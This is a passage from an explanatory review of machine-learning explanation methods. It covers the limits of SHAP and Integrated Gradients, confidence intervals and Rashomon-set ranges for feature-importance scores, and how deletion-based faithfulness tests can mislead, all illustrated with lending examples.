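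Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the output rises with the feature near the input, and the alternative is that it falls. The user follows some rule that turns the scores into a decision, possibly with the help of a coin. The rule's specificity is its chance of keeping the null when the null is true, and its sensitivity is its chance of rejecting the null when the alternative is true. Both are worst cases, calculated for the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem states that for every possible rule,

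specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A user who ignored the scores and rejected the null with probability 0.3 would have a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3, which also add up to 1. So no rule based on the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

To prove this, Bilodeau and colleagues show that a model can combine any local behaviour with any score. Suppose we want a score of 1 for an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, and we care about how the model behaves between 0.8 and 1.2. The model f(x) = x has this score and rises throughout that range. Another model could rise in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1.2 at x = 0.8, then fall along 2 − x. It also outputs 1 at x = 1, so it has the same score. A rule that uses only the score must therefore reject the null with the same probability, h, for both models. It is right about the first model with probability 1 − h and about the second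 with probability h.

The same construction works in reverse, giving two models that behave identically near the input but have very different scores. With several features, each of the theorem's models is a sum of one function per feature, and linearity lets the proof handle each feature separately.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two practical tasks. For recourse, the user asks whether the average output is higher after small increases in a feature or after small decreases. For spurious features, such as the watermark, the user asks whether small changes leave the output unchanged or can move it by at least ε. Neither SHAP nor Integrated Gradients is guaranteed to do better than guessing on either task.

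Researchers in a study of cancer trials took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival comparison. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it concerns continuous features and a trial either applies a rule or doesn't. The inference is still unsafe, as the example of the self-employed applicant with savings showed.

### Do trained networks behave this badly?

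A theorem about the worst model in a class doesn't show whether training tends to produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and chose 20 test cases. For each feature they examined, they made 20 copies of each test case, moving the feature by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction. They then ran the network on the copies to find the correct answers to the recourse and spurious-feature questions.

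SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every comparison. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered inputs, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method did about as well as guessing. But the image tests were about single pixels, and few people want to know how a network responds to one pixel.

The recourse results may understate how much information the scores contain. In the test, a score above a threshold was taken to mean that increasing the feature would raise the output, regardless of whether the feature was above or below its baseline. This rule can fail even for a linear model, as it did for the applicant with an income of 20. It should work better when the baseline is each feature's minimum, because no feature can then be below it. Integrated Gradients did generally do better with minimum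 values than with averages as the baseline. Some of the failure may therefore be due to how the scores were interpreted in the test, though real users also interpret them this way.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. To find out what the loan model would predict if an applicant entered an income of 50 instead of 40, the bank can run the model once with 50 entered. The bank doesn't need a theory of feature importance to do this.

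It is harder to show that a model never reacts to a feature within some range, because it might react between the points that the analyst tried. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore assume that the output can't change faster than L times the change in the inputs. They test n random changes of up to δ in a feature and conclude that the model is sensitive if the output ever moves. According to their theorem, this never raises a false alarm, and it detects a model whose output can move by ε with probability

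1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five evaluations would detect the change 92 per cent of the time. For a watermark of ten pixels that may all change together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent detection would take roughly 20,000 evaluations.

These figures are too optimistic because the formula doesn't account for reactions at the edge of the range. If the output moves only when all ten pixels are near their largest allowed change, the region that triggers the reaction is half as wide in each direction as the formula assumes, and random testing needs about 22 million evaluations. Evenly spaced tests need fewer. Under the same assumptions, three well-placed values are certain to reveal any such reaction to one feature, so ten features need 3¹⁰ combinations, or about 59,000, and twenty need 3.5 billion. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that some exponential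 growth is unavoidable without stronger assumptions, so direct queries are best for questions about one change or a few features.

### When does an explanation rule anything out?

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask more generally whether an explanation tells the user anything about the model beyond the prediction. They don't specify what she wants to know.

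Suppose a user knows that the model is one of the three functions in the first table. She sees a prediction of 1 for the input 1, which rules out x − x². A SHAP score of 1 doesn't help her distinguish the remaining two functions, because both have that score. She could identify the function from its slope at the input.

The user starts with a class of possible functions. The prediction narrows it to the functions that give that prediction for this case, and the explanation narrows it further to those that would also have produced the same explanation. Günther and colleagues call an explanation non-trivial if it rules out at least one function, and informative if the remaining class is also less complex than the class before the explanation.

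Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit pure noise. To calculate it, we draw n cases, label each one +1 or −1 by flipping a coin, and find the function in the class whose outputs agree best with the labels. The complexity is the average of this best agreement over many draws. If a class can fit any labels, we learn little about how a model will behave on new cases from knowing that it belongs to the class.

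"The model predicts 17 per cent because its output is 17 per cent" is a perfectly faithful explanation, but it is trivial. A slope of zero in a small decision tree is not trivial, but it is still uninformative. Trees have flat outputs with sudden steps, so the slope rules out only trees with a step exactly at the input.

Günther and colleagues apply this definition to several kinds of explanation besides importance scores. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above 50 and savings above 10", reported with the share of matching cases that get the same decision. A counterfactual is an input that gets a different decision.

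| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials; linear functions with tiny ripples | Linear functions; functions with limited slope and curvature; polynomials of limited degree and coefficients |
| Marginal SHAP | Decision trees of any depth; sums of such trees, one per feature | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
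| Any counterfactual | Trees of any depth; all continuous functions | Trees of limited depth; functions with limited slope, if the output there is also known |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | Trees of any depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | Trees of any depth; all continuous functions |

The last two work for such large classes because they describe a whole region. If the nearest input with a different decision is 5 units away, every input closer than that gets the same decision. But most counterfactual software searches for a nearby example without guaranteeing that it is the nearest.

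The result for sums of one-feature trees is the most surprising. In such a model, the SHAP score of income is exactly income's contribution minus its average contribution. But if the tree for income can have any number of steps, even this exact score at an income of 40 implies nothing about income's contribution at 41.

According to Günther and colleagues, developers can make explanations informative either by disclosing that the model belongs to a simpler class or by adding information about the surrounding region. For gradients, they suggest reporting a radius within which the slope changes by at most δ per unit of distance. For the model 3x − 2x² at an input of 1, a developer could report a slope of −1 and a δ of 4. Users would then know that increasing the input by 0.1 changes the output by −0.1, give or take 0.02, a range that includes the true change of −0.12.

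### How much do the restrictions buy?

Both results depend on the user knowing little about the model. Günther and colleagues conclude that without a promise of simplicity or local stability, current local explanations provide no tangible information. They also doubt that these explanations are suitable for audits or for the right to an explanation in the European Union's AI Act. This goes further than the theorems, because a bank's model isn't an arbitrary differentiable function or a tree of unlimited depth, and someone who knows how the bank trained it can exclude many possibilities.

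By the same standard, direct queries would also be worthless for arbitrary continuous functions. A counterfactual is in effect the result of one query, and knowing a continuous function's value at one point doesn't restrict its value at any other point. Queries become useful once the user can assume a limit on the slope. Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy relies on this assumption, and so does any sensible use of a gradient. They present the gradient as reliable for sufficiently small changes, but how small depends on the model. The functions 0 and 100x² both have a slope of 0 at x = 0, but at x = 0.1 the second has reached 1.

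A limit on the slope helps SHAP much less. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their impossibility result still holds under such a limit, although a very tight one rules out some behaviors. For example, if the slope can't exceed 1, a score of 1 over a distance of 1 is possible only if the output rose steadily all the way to the input, but a score of 0.5 is possible if the output rose by 0.75 and then fell by 0.25.

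Limiting how fast the slope can change gives a more useful guarantee. With one feature, let d be the distance from the baseline up to the input, and suppose the slope changes by at most β per unit. Then

| slope at the input − score/d | ≤ βd/2

For 3x − 2x², β is 4. With a baseline of 0, the score is 1, which implies only that the slope is between −1 and 3. With a baseline of 0.9, the score is 1 − 1.08 = −0.08, so the slope must be between −1 and −0.6. The model and input are the same in both cases, but only the score from the closer baseline is enough to determine the slope's sign.

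The baseline also matters in Bilodeau and colleagues' average-case result. They consider functions such as ax² − x at an input of 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and show that the score and the slope have opposite signs for more than a quarter of them. Their proof assumes a baseline distribution with mean 0. If half of the baseline is at −0.9 and half at 0.9, the signs disagree for 31 per cent of functions, but if all of it is at 0.9, they disagree for about 1 per cent.

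With several features, the baseline x′ can match the case x in every feature except the one in question. That feature's score is then f(x) − f(x′), which you can get by querying the model directly, without the Shapley formula. This baseline is the best one for a question about one particular change. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and Integrated Gradients, approximate the model locally and differ only in the neighbourhood and the measure of error they use. For a user who cares about a 10 per cent pay rise, the neighbourhood should therefore be about that size.

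Smoothness doesn't have to make a model less accurate, at least for images. Günther and colleagues cite image classifiers with high accuracy and low curvature. However, they can't say how small β must be for an explanation to be useful in practice, because their definition counts any reduction in complexity. The definition also doesn't specify what the user learns. Their proof that SHAP is informative for shallow trees uses only the sum of the scores, which reveals the model's average prediction. That average is informative under their definition, but it doesn't help an applicant decide which number on the form to change.

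Requiring the model to be additive with smooth curves is a more useful restriction. The bank can print the curve for income, and anyone can read from it the effect of going from 40 to 50, whatever the applicant's savings. If the bank needs interactions or uses a model made of decision trees, it can run the model for each change that applicants are likely to ask about.

Applicants usually can't run the model, so they have to trust what the bank reports, including any promise about smoothness. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies what happens when users or an outside auditor pool the decisions and explanations they have received and check them for consistency. It derives upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this check requires. An auditor with access to the model can also test a promised change directly, by entering it and comparing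 the new prediction with the one the bank reported.

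## How uncertain is an importance score?

If a bank runs its explanation software twice on the same rejected application, it can get two different explanations. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* gives an example from German credit data. In one run, the three features with the largest scores were the amount of credit, the applicant's existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another run, they were her savings, her checking account and her credit history. The model, the application and the prediction (a confident rejection) were the same in both runs, and only the software's random sampling differed.

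A score can be in doubt for six reasons:

- The software tries only a sample of the possible feature orders or altered inputs.
- The background data are themselves a sample.
- The test set that measures prediction error is finite.
- Training the model again would produce a somewhat different model.
- Many different models may predict about equally well.
- The analyst may be unsure which quantity to estimate, or which causal graph is right.

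A 95 per cent interval usually allows for one or two of these and treats the rest as settled.

### Sampled orders and sampled backgrounds

A Shapley value is an average over orders, so an estimate from a random sample of orders has an ordinary standard error. If a feature's contributions have standard deviation s, the average over m random orders has a standard error of s/√m, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. In the first lending example, income lowered the predicted risk by 4 points when it came first and by 2 when it came second, so its score was −3 and s was 1. With 100 sampled orders, the standard error is 0.1 and a 95 per cent interval is about −3 ± 0.2.

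This standard error can be zero even when the score is well off. In the loan model, the marginal score of an income of 40 is −0.2 × (40 − average income) in every order, so the contributions don't vary and s = 0. But the average income is estimated from the background data, which often has only 100 rows. If incomes have a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 20, the average of 100 rows has a standard error of 2, so the score has a standard error of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Two standard errors either side gives an interval of −2 ± 0.8, and sampling more orders would not reveal this uncertainty.

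*Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) studies a similar problem in which the payoffs are themselves random. An analyst draws G versions of the game and samples m orders in each. If B is the variance of the Shapley value between games and W is the variance of the contributions within a game, the average has variance

B/G + W/(Gm)

Sampling more orders reduces only the second term. In the paper's experiments, the variance fell roughly in proportion to 1/G, and sampling the games was the main source of error.

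*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* measured how much explanations vary by explaining the same test cases five times with different samples of 100 background rows, and five times with retrained models. On two datasets of about 45,000 cases, resampling the background generally caused more disagreement than retraining did. Retraining generally caused more on two datasets with fewer than 1,000 cases, which makes sense because a model trained on a few hundred patients depends heavily on chance. Some of the disagreement seen when resampling the background may have come from the sampled sets of features, because the researchers could not control that sampling in every run.

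Better sampling of the background made the scores more stable but left the rankings about as unstable as before. Replacing the background with a few cluster centres made repeated runs agree more closely, but the scores could then be far from those based on all the training data, so agreement between runs is poor evidence of accuracy.

In 2020, Slack and colleagues proposed Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP, an early attempt to attach intervals to local scores. The Bayesian version of LIME fits a regression to altered copies of a case and returns a distribution for each coefficient. The distribution is wide if there are few copies or if a straight line fits them badly. With more copies, the interval narrows around the score that LIME would return after unlimited sampling. The interval doesn't account for how the score might change if the model were retrained, or for an unsuitable definition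 of "close to the original".

### Finite test data

Permutation importance and LOCO are differences in average loss, so an analyst can also give them ordinary standard errors. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) writes the LOCO estimate as an average over n test cases:

estimated LOCO = (1/n) Σ [ loss without Xⱼ − loss with Xⱼ ]

In the repayment example, with a correlation of 0.9 and a noise variance of 1, income has a LOCO of 0.19 and the individual differences have a standard deviation of 0.91. A typical 95 per cent interval would run from 0.01 to 0.37 with 100 test cases, and from 0.13 to 0.25 with 1,000.

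These numbers assume that both models are the best possible. If they aren't, the interval applies only to those two models. It may then exclude the population value no matter how large the test set is, because the two models' errors may not cancel.

The usual formula is also unreliable when a feature is irrelevant, because the best model with the feature is identical to the best model without it. Every difference in loss is then zero, so there is no variation to estimate. In a simulation by Du and colleagues, 90 per cent LOCO intervals for irrelevant features contained the true value between 94 and 99 per cent of the time. The intervals were wider than necessary, which guards against false discoveries but makes weak features harder to detect.

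A bank that wants to know about its learning procedure, not one fitted model, has to refit. The software of Burk and colleagues lets an analyst repeatedly split the data, train on one part, compute the score on the other, and apply a corrected t-test that Nadeau and Bengio published in 2003. The correction is necessary because the training sets overlap, so the results are not independent. An ordinary standard error divides the variance by the number of splits, K. The corrected version multiplies the variance by

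1/K + (test cases / training cases)

With 25 splits and 90 per cent of the data used for training, this factor is 0.151 instead of 0.04, so the interval is nearly twice as wide.

Burk and colleagues cite work supporting this test for permutation importance with 10 to 15 splits, but say that nobody has specifically examined it for LOCO. They leave out the usual intervals for SAGE because the coverage of those intervals is unclear. SAGE uses the Shapley formula to divide a model's overall predictive performance among its features. They also warn about testing many features at once. With 20 irrelevant features and a 5 per cent threshold, an analyst should expect one false discovery on average.

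### Credit that moves when the bank refits

Refitting matters most when features are correlated. Suppose the bank fits a linear regression to n past loans from the repayment example. If income and deposits were uncorrelated, each coefficient would have a variance of σ²/n. With a correlation of ρ, the variance is

σ² / [ n(1 − ρ²) ]

If two features in a linear regression have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of each estimated coefficient is 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. With 100 loans, features scaled to a variance of 1, and a noise variance of 1, the standard error rises from 0.10 to 0.23.

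When the estimated coefficient of income is too high, that of deposits is usually too low, so their sum has a standard error of only 0.10. The true coefficients are both 1, but a sample could easily give 1.3 and 0.7. The two estimates would differ by at least that much in about 18 per cent of samples.

| | x₁ + x₂ | 1.3x₁ + 0.7x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error | 1 | 1.018 |
| Permutation importance of income | 2 | 3.30 |
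| Permutation importance of deposits | 2 | 1.02 |

Income looks three times as important as deposits in the second model, although that model's error is less than 2 per cent higher than the first's. The two models' predictions for the same borrower typically differ by about 0.13, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 1.95 in predictions across borrowers. A bank that monitored only accuracy would not notice the change in importance.

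One remedy is to report a combined score for income and deposits. For a borrower with x₁ = x₂ = 1, each marginal Shapley value is 1 with a 95 per cent interval of about ±0.45, but their sum is 2 ± 0.2. The data therefore determine the pair's total importance much more precisely than each feature's share of it.

Regression software allows for this kind of uncertainty, provided the linear model is right. For forests and neural networks, analysts can retrain the model on bootstrap samples, drawn at random with replacement from the original data. But some bootstrap methods don't retrain the model. *φ-Table*, for example, resamples the cases to be explained and keeps the model fixed. Its confidence intervals also treat the choice of features as fixed, even though the paper uses SHAP on the same cases to choose them.

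In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) separate uncertainty due to a lack of training data from uncertainty due to overlapping classes. When the first kind is high, they withhold the explanation, since a model trained on slightly different cases might treat the same input differently. This seems sensible for a reader who wants to learn about the world, but a rejected applicant may still need to know which number on her form led this model to reject her.

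### Intervals for average SHAP scores

Analysts often combine local SHAP scores into a global score by averaging their absolute or squared values over many cases. These averages are too high if the local scores contain random errors, because errors of opposite sign no longer cancel. A feature with no effect might get local scores of 0.1 and −0.1 by chance, and its average absolute score would be 0.1. Averaging over more cases doesn't remove this error.

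Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, derive confidence intervals that correct for it. The intervals are for the average of |φ(X)|ᵖ, which is the mean absolute score when p = 1 and the mean squared score when p = 2. The local score φ uses the marginal value function and explains the true average outcome for given features, E[Y | X = x], not a particular fitted model.

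For example, take p = 2 and suppose a case's true score is 1 but the estimate is 1.1. The squared estimate is 1.21, which is 0.21 too high. The correction adds 2 × 1.1 × (true score − 1.1), or −0.22, which gives 0.99 and reduces the error to 0.01. Since the true score is unknown, the method can replace it with a contribution computed with one randomly drawn background case, which equals the true score on average. A second correction uses the actual outcomes to offset errors in the estimated relation between X and Y.

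The case p = 1 is harder because the absolute value is not differentiable at zero. Whitehouse and colleagues replace |u| with the smooth function |u| tanh(β|u|) and increase β with the sample size so that the approximation error disappears quickly enough.

The resulting intervals reach their stated coverage as the sample grows under several conditions, including that the outcome is bounded and the estimated local scores converge faster than n^(−1/4). Without the corrections, the scores would have to converge faster than n^(−1/2), which is generally impossible. If the feature is irrelevant, the normal approximation fails, as it does for LOCO. For this case, Whitehouse and colleagues set a minimum for the estimated variance, which keeps the interval valid but can make it too wide.

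Another condition limits how unusual the marginal rule's artificial combinations can be compared with real cases. For two normally distributed features, it holds only if their correlation is between -0.5 and 0.5, although Whitehouse and colleagues call the condition mild. The repayment example fails it because the correlation there is 0.9. Any dataset that contains income, debt and the ratio of the two also fails it, because some artificial combinations are impossible. The intervals might still work reasonably well in such data, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

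### Intervals for one case

Conformal inference builds intervals by ranking. Suppose an analyst has scores for 99 calibration cases, and a new case comes from the same population. The new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of falling between the fifth-lowest and fifth-highest of the 99. This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

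In *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals*, Chandy, Johnson and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to whole types of data, such as a brain scan or a genetic test. They use half of the data to fit a model for every combination of data types. They use the other half to compute, for each case, how much each type reduces the prediction loss, averaged by the Shapley formula. They then estimate how the upper and lower limits of these scores vary with the inputs, which gives an interval for a new patient. The interval contains the patient's score with at least the stated probability minus a term that depends on how much the analyst smooths the limits. This guarantee holds on average over groups of similar patients, not for each patient separately.

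The interval is wide mainly because the new patient's outcome is unknown, and more data would not change that. In the repayment example, adding income to deposits lowers the squared error by 0.19 on average, but it makes the prediction worse for 43 per cent of borrowers. A 90 per cent interval for one borrower would therefore include zero even if the bank were certain that income improves predictions overall. Confidence intervals for LOCO instead measure uncertainty about the average improvement.

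Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, ask how much a few extra training cases could change a score. A decision tree sorts cases into leaves and predicts the share of each class in the leaf. If n of a leaf's N training cases have diabetes, and m extra cases of unknown class arrive, the share must lie between

n/(N + m) and (n + m)/(N + m)

Adding two cases to a leaf with 2 diabetics out of 5 can change its value from 0.40 to as low as 0.29 or as high as 0.57. In a leaf with 200 diabetics out of 500, the value stays between 0.398 and 0.402. As long as the tree's splits stay the same, every SHAP score is a weighted sum of the leaf values, so Zhu and colleagues can find the placement of the extra cases that changes a score the most.

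Zhu and colleagues illustrate the method with a patient whom a tree classified as non-diabetic. With two extra cases, the glucose score ranged in size from 0.133 to 0.141, the body mass index score ranged from 0.122 to 0.135, and the age score reached at most 0.073. Glucose and body mass index are thus the top two features, but their ranges overlap, so either could be first. Comparing the ranges may overstate this uncertainty, because the lowest glucose score and the highest body mass index score may require different placements of the same two cases. They suggest computing the range of the difference between the scores instead.

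To check the intervals, they retrained each model on 100 bootstrap samples and compared the two sets of interval widths across features. The rank correlation was 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees and 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests. For forests, then, the method is a quick way to find out which scores are fragile. Some of the agreement may come from features that the forest hardly uses, whose scores stay near zero under both methods. A high rank correlation also doesn't show that the intervals are wide enough, and they have no coverage guarantee. The method keeps the splits fixed, although extra cases could change them.

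### All the models that predict well

Retraining shows which models a particular procedure tends to produce, but that procedure may never produce other models that predict just as well. The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many good models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, in the paper that defined model reliance, also defined model class reliance. The analyst chooses a class of models and a tolerance ε, and keeps every model whose expected loss is within ε of the best. This is the Rashomon set. Model class reliance is then the range

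[ smallest reliance in the set, largest reliance in the set ]

Importance measured as a difference in loss also has a range. In the repayment example, the best linear model has a squared error of 1, and income has a permutation importance of 2. With a tolerance of 0.05, the importance of income ranges from 0.55 to 4.35. Every linear model within that tolerance relies on income to some degree, but how much depends largely on which model the bank happens to use.

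This range differs from a confidence interval because it would be equally wide with unlimited data. It also depends on the tolerance, which the data don't determine. With a tolerance of 0.01, the range is 1.24 to 2.94. With a tolerance of 0.19, the set includes the model 1.9x₂, which ignores income, so the range starts at zero. LOCO is therefore the smallest tolerance at which the bank could use a model that ignores the feature.

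The bank could set ε to the smallest difference in accuracy it can detect. With 1,000 test cases, the measured difference between the best model and one that is 0.01 worse has a standard error of about 0.006. The bank couldn't reliably tell these two models apart, so it has little reason to exclude the second.

*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) lists the good models, in this case small decision trees, instead of only finding the extremes. It ranks features by how much worse the best trees become when a feature is unavailable, using either the single best tree or at least 10,000 good ones. Agreement between these two rankings, measured by Kendall's τ (−1 for opposite orders, 1 for identical ones), was 0.71 on a diabetes dataset, 0.02 on "anneal" and −0.22 on "bank". With the best 100 trees in place of the single tree, the values rose to 0.89, 0.59 and 0.64, so a modest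 collection of trees can remove much of the instability.

*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) collects near-optimal regression models that use only a few features. For each feature, it reports the share of models that include it and its lowest, highest and average importance. These summaries help distinguish a feature that nearly every good model needs from one that has many substitutes. But a collection may contain hundreds of slight variations on one model, so the share isn't the probability that a feature matters.

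### Variables that nobody recorded

All of these good models use only the features in the dataset. In *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025) show how a feature's importance interval can change when more features become available. They used credit records from FICO, a credit-scoring company, to predict default risk. When the share of accounts with a balance was the only feature, its importance interval excluded zero. As they added other features, the interval came to include zero. The interval for an external risk estimate stayed above zero throughout.

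UNIVERSE is a method for bounding the importance a feature would have if the unrecorded variables were also available. Fixing the unrecorded variables at one value at a time gives a separate prediction function for each value. The analyst states a limit on how badly any of these functions would predict for the population as a whole. The set of all models within that limit must then contain all of these functions.

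Suppose the bank in the job-security example records income but not job security. One of the two functions predicts a 5 per cent default risk for every borrower, and the other predicts 25 per cent. Neither uses income. Each has an expected squared error of 0.1375 over all borrowers, compared with 0.1239 for the best model based on income. If the bank sets its limit at 0.1375 or higher, the set includes both functions, and the range for income includes the correct value, zero. But the bank can't work out from data on income and default alone that the limit should be that high, so the guarantee depends on the analyst's judgement of what is missing.

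UNIVERSE also allows for the finite sample by raising the limit further, by

(largest loss − smallest loss) × √[ ln(C/δ) / 2n ]

where C is at least the number of models in the set and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With a loss between 0 and 1, a million models, 10,000 cases and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the limit rises by 0.029. With 1,000 cases it rises by 0.092, which could admit many poor models and make the interval too wide to be useful. Donnelly and colleagues report that their intervals were narrow enough to support conclusions in partly simulated data.

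UNIVERSE intervals still describe predictive importance, so a correct interval can include zero for a feature that affects the outcome only through another feature in the model.

### Precise estimates of different quantities

| Interval | What it allows for | What it treats as settled |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error over sampled orders | Sampled orders | Background data, model |
| Spread over runs with new backgrounds | Sampled orders and background data | Model |
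| Bayesian LIME and SHAP | Sampled altered inputs | Model |
| Test-set interval for LOCO or permutation importance | Finite test data | Fitted models |
| Corrected t-test | Finite test data, refitting | Learning procedure |
| Whitehouse and colleagues | Finite data, errors in the estimated regression | Regularity conditions |
| Chandy and colleagues | Differences between cases, unknown outcomes | Fitted models |
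| Interval-valued SHAP | Changes in leaf values | Tree structure, background data |
| Model class reliance | Choice among good models | Model class, tolerance |
| UNIVERSE | Choice among good models, finite data, unrecorded variables | Model class, limit on the loss |

None of these intervals accounts for uncertainty about which quantity to estimate. In the first lending example, 100 sampled orders gave income a score of −3 ± 0.2. With the other value for "income alone", 15 instead of 11, the same number of orders gives −1 ± 0.2. Both intervals are correct, and sampling more orders would only narrow them. Combining them into one interval from −3.2 to −0.8 would suggest that the true score might be −2, which neither definition implies.

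It is better to report one interval for each definition or causal graph that remains plausible. The model f(x) = x₁ with a correlation of 0.8 shows what such a report could look like. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 cases and wants the score of x₂ at the point (1, 1):

| Value function | Assumed graph | Score of x₂ | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | None needed | 0 | Exact |
| Conditional | None needed | 0.4 | 0.38 to 0.42 |
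| Causal | X₁ → X₂ | 0 | Exact |
| Causal | X₁ ← hidden cause → X₂ | 0 | Exact |
| Causal | X₂ → X₁ | 0.4 | 0.38 to 0.42 |

The scores differ between rows by far more than the error within any row. The choice between the marginal and conditional rows depends on the reader's purpose, but the three causal rows estimate the same quantity under different assumptions, and an experiment that sets X₂ could rule some of them out. Averaging the causal rows would give 0.13, which is wrong under every graph in the table.

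The graph may also be partly right, with X₂ affecting X₁ but a hidden cause accounting for some of their association. If the hidden cause contributes c to the correlation of 0.8, the causal score of x₂ is (0.8 − c)/2. The score falls below 0.1 only if c exceeds 0.6, which is three quarters of the correlation. The data can't determine c, but someone who knows how the two features arise may be able to judge whether a hidden cause that strong is plausible.

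## How can a score be tested against a known right answer?

A confidence interval shows how much an estimate might vary, but not whether the software estimates the right quantity. Checking that requires comparing the scores with a known right answer, which depends on the target quantity. In the thermometer example, the model f(x) = x₁ + x₂ recovers the temperature from a reading, x₁, and the thermometer's error, x₂, which is unrelated to the temperature. The right scores are 1 and 1 if the target is the change in output per unit of each input, but 1 and 0 if it is each feature's covariance with the output. A method that matches one pair of scores exactly will fail a test against the other, even if its code has no bugs.

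Many people who use explanations have no known right answer to test them against. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners for *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*. Nine used only models simple enough to read directly. The other 34 had used methods for explaining an already trained model. Of these, 15 compared the explanations with expert knowledge, 13 ran sanity checks from their own field, 12 used a quantitative measure and 4 ran a user study (they could choose several answers). Eight had not checked, and five of them assumed the explanations were correct because the explanations matched what they expected. Fifteen said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. The sample is small and mostly academic, so the exact shares are weak evidence about users in general.

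Checking an explanation against expert knowledge is risky when the model may have learned something unexpected. An expert on religion would have rejected the explanation that highlighted "Posting" in the newsgroup messages, even though it correctly described the classifier.

Published research relies more on faithfulness tests, which usually remove or alter high-scoring features and measure the change in the model's output or accuracy. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify the claims of 617 explainability papers from three machine-learning conferences. The language model classified 56 per cent of the papers as claiming to test faithfulness and 11 per cent as claiming to include a user study.

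### Deletion and insertion

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, describes the standard deletion test, also called pixel flipping:

1. Rank the features of one case from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace the top feature with some neutral value and run the model again.
3. Work down the list in the same way, recording the output after each replacement.

In a deletion test, the faster the output falls, the better the ranking. An insertion test starts from a blank input and restores the features in order of their scores, so a good ranking should make the output rise quickly. Researchers usually summarise each test's output curve by the area under it. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single number.

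Passing the test shows that replacing the top-ranked features changes the output quickly. It doesn't show whether the sizes of the scores are right, because the test uses only their order. For example, scores of 10 and 1 produce the same curves as scores of 2 and 1.

The output can also fall for the wrong reason. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that an image with scattered missing pixels looks unlike anything the network saw in training, so the output drops partly because the image is strange and partly because information is missing. In the 2020 review's own comparison, Integrated Gradients made the output fall fastest at first, but the output then levelled off. The review attributes this to adversarial examples, small changes that fool a network without removing much of what a person would recognise.

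Later work has confirmed that the choice of neutral value matters. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues, with theory and examples, that the ranking of attribution methods on these tests is highly sensitive to this choice. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, found that Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout had the best deletion results under every replacement rule, but the rule determined which of the two came first.

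Some tests for language models remove more of a word the higher its score is, so they remove more text when a method gives high scores to many words than when it singles out a few. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that this can penalise methods unfairly, and adjusts the test for the amount of information it is expected to remove.

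### When the method and the test share a rule

A deletion test favours methods that use the same replacement rule as the test. Suppose a bank's credit score is simply income plus savings, in thousands. An applicant has an income of 50 and savings of 40, while the averages are 40 and 10. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives income a score of 50 and savings a score of 40. Marginal Shapley values compare the applicant with the average and give 10 and 30. Here are the outputs as the test removes first one feature and then the other:

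| Order of removal | Replacing with zero | Replacing with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then savings | 90, 40, 0 | 90, 80, 50 |
| Savings, then income | 90, 50, 0 | 90, 60, 50 |

If the test replaces features with zero, the output falls faster when income is replaced first, so Integrated Gradients wins. If it replaces them with their averages, the output falls faster when savings are replaced first, so the Shapley values win. Both methods are exactly right about this model, and each loses only when the test measures what the other method measures. The LendingClub experiment, in which marginal Shapley values beat conditional ones, had the same flaw.

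Published gains can be hard to interpret for this reason. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) compares RISE, which scores pixels by covering random parts of an image, with a modified version, RISE+. For one image network, RISE+ reduced the area under the deletion curve by 14 per cent, and by 25 per cent on a modified test, Deletion+. We can't tell from these numbers whether the modified test revealed a real improvement more clearly or whether the new method and the new test share assumptions.

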